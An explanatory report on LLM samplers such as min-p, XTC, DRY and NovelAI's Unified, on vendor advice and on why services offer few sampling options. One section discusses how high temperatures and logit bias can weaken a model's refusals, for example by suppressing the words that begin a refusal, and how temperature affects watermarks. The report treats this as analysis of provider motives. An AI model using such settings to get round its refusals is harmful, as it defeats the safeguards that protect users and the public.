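Min-p has been in use since 2023, according to one of its authors, and XTC dates from 2024. llama.cpp's *server : add missing docs* added XTC to the server's manual by October 2025. Its title suggests that the sampler was already in the program by then.

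### What companies advise

Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, recommends using all penalties sparingly. It says a strong penalty makes a model avoid common or important words, which can harm the text more than the repetition did. For reasoning models, it recommends the developer's own settings and warns that other settings noticeably reduce performance. It gives no measurements for either claim, although the first agrees with the tests of code and JSON.

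Together AI's advice on structured output is more doubtful. It recommends temperature 0 (greedy decoding) because such tasks have one right answer. This avoids random mistakes, but greedy decoding and structured output are both especially prone to loops. The advice may work better for a large model doing a short extraction than for a small model generating a long table.

Aspose's *repetition penalty*, a help page for a programming library, recommends more penalising, with a default of 1.1 for most chat, 1.15 for occasional loops and 1.2 for persistent ones. If 1.2 fails, it suggests switching to DRY. These values can't suit every model, because the same penalty has a much stronger effect on some models than on others.

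#### NovelAI's approach

NovelAI's *Kevin's Sampling Laboratory* recommends editing the text before adjusting a sampler. It advises writers to delete the first repeated sentence, because the model will repeat more and more if it is left in. This matches the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which changing the first two tokens of a loop prevented most loops from returning. Editing works only if someone reads the text as the model produces it, which is normal for a novelist but not for an automated service.

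The page also advises using one sampler, or two at most. Its author says that presets with more samplers do worse in practice because nobody, not even an experienced designer, tunes them properly.

The page also recommends against changing the order of the tokens by probability. This would rule out XTC, which the page doesn't mention. For example, "a" may be more likely than "an" because most of the suitable nouns start with a consonant. Ranking "an" above "a" then pushes the model toward the few that start with a vowel, although the sampler has no information about which noun is better.

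NovelAI's own sampler, Unified, flattens the top of the distribution without reordering it. For a token with log-probability ℓ, it calculates a new score:

score = ℓ · (Linear + H · Conf) − ℓ² · Quad

H is the entropy, and Linear, Quad and Conf are settings. The squared term lowers very unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. With Linear at 0 and Quad and Conf at their suggested starting values of 1/3 and −1/6, the probabilities in the box example change as follows.

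| | letter | key | ring | map | spider | tooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45% | 25% | 12% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| After | 39% | 29% | 15% | 9% | 6% | 3% |

The most and least likely words lose some probability, and the middle ones gain. This discourages the obvious word much more gently than XTC, which would remove "letter" and "key" altogether when it acts. Unified's developer wrote the page and admits that its advice is biased toward that sampler. The page contains no tests comparing Unified with other samplers.

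### Why services offer few samplers

Together AI describes temperature, top-k, top-p, the three older penalties and logit bias, which lets a user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Its guide to sampling doesn't mention min-p, DRY or XTC. Some services restrict even the basic settings. In a 2025 online discussion, a user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted only a temperature of 1 when reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted other values.

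In the same discussion, a researcher who co-wrote the min-p paper said that providers withhold most samplers "because they enable alignment breaking", and called this the only explanation. The researcher cited no statement from a provider, so the claim about motive is conjecture.

High temperatures weaken refusals somewhat, and min-p keeps text readable at those temperatures. Min-p could therefore plausibly make a harmful answer usable when it would otherwise have been gibberish.

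At a given temperature, min-p only removes options, so any text it can produce could also appear without it, though perhaps less often. The researcher also complained that services allow temperatures only from 0 to 2, and 2 is the highest temperature at which Howard and colleagues measured a loss of refusals. Logit bias is a more direct risk than min-p because a user can nearly ban the words that usually begin a refusal. Together AI offers it anyway, although a company that hosts open models has less reason to restrict it, since anyone can download the models and use any sampler.

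At least one commercial service, NovelAI, lets customers use min-p, locally typical sampling and several other samplers, and change the order in which they are applied. But a fiction service has different priorities from a general assistant, so NovelAI's choices are weak evidence of why larger companies offer fewer of these options.

#### Other explanations

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the reason was the amount of computation required. That is unlikely for min-p, which needs less computation than top-p because it doesn't have to rank the tokens. It is more plausible for DRY, which searches the earlier text at every step and must do so separately for each customer. Sampling can take enough time to matter. For example, one of Ollama's November updates made top-k faster for models with large vocabularies.

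A company can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in a model's choice of words to identify its output later. High temperatures seem more likely to strengthen than to break watermarks that work by favouring certain tokens, because these watermarks need several plausible tokens to choose from and a high temperature provides more. The min-p researcher, by contrast, suggested that high temperatures probably break watermarks. Greedy decoding, which services already allow, leaves the least room for this kind of watermark.

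A simpler explanation for the missing samplers is that more settings give customers more ways to make the output worse. NovelAI describes its list of samplers as leading to "a paralysis of choices that nobody can understand", and Together AI tells customers to check the prompt before adjusting the sampler. Neither company gives this as a reason for leaving a sampler out, but it explains the absence of min-p, DRY and XTC equally well, without assuming that any of them weakens refusals.

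A provider may also have more than one of these motives. It might leave out DRY because of its cost and XTC because few customers ask for it. Supporting the alignment explanation would require a provider's own account of the decision, or at least tests showing that the missing samplers weaken refusals more than the available ones do.

### What adoption and user reports can show

If a piece of software includes a sampler, we can infer that someone wanted it and that it wasn't too hard to build, but not how many people use it. The min-p paper's adoption figures, which were withdrawn, had the same problem.

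Defaults make usage even harder to interpret. Min-p is on by default in llama.cpp, so many people use it without choosing it. DRY and XTC are off by default, so people who use them there have usually decided to. Their choice is better evidence that they find the sampler useful, but they are also the people most bothered by loops or clichés, so a sampler could help them and still make the average user's text worse.

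User reports conflict on whether a repetition penalty helps. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user whose compressed Gemma 4 model kept looping while it reasoned reported good results after adjusting the penalty, which had been off. In *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0*, a discussion of GLM-4.7-Flash, users recommended turning the penalty off, and one found compressed versions fairly reliable without it. Both reports may be right, since the models differ.

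Chance could also explain some of these successes. Suppose a model loops in 20% of its answers. A user who changes a setting that has no effect still has a 33% chance of seeing five answers in a row without a loop. That chance drops below 5% only at 14 answers in a row. People who get five good answers may post their settings as a solution, while those who still see loops try something else.

User reports can reveal problems that controlled tests have missed. For example, early users of the XTC sampler complained about overlong answers. To find out whether a setting helps, a user can run the same prompts many times with and without it and check the answers for new mistakes as well as loops.
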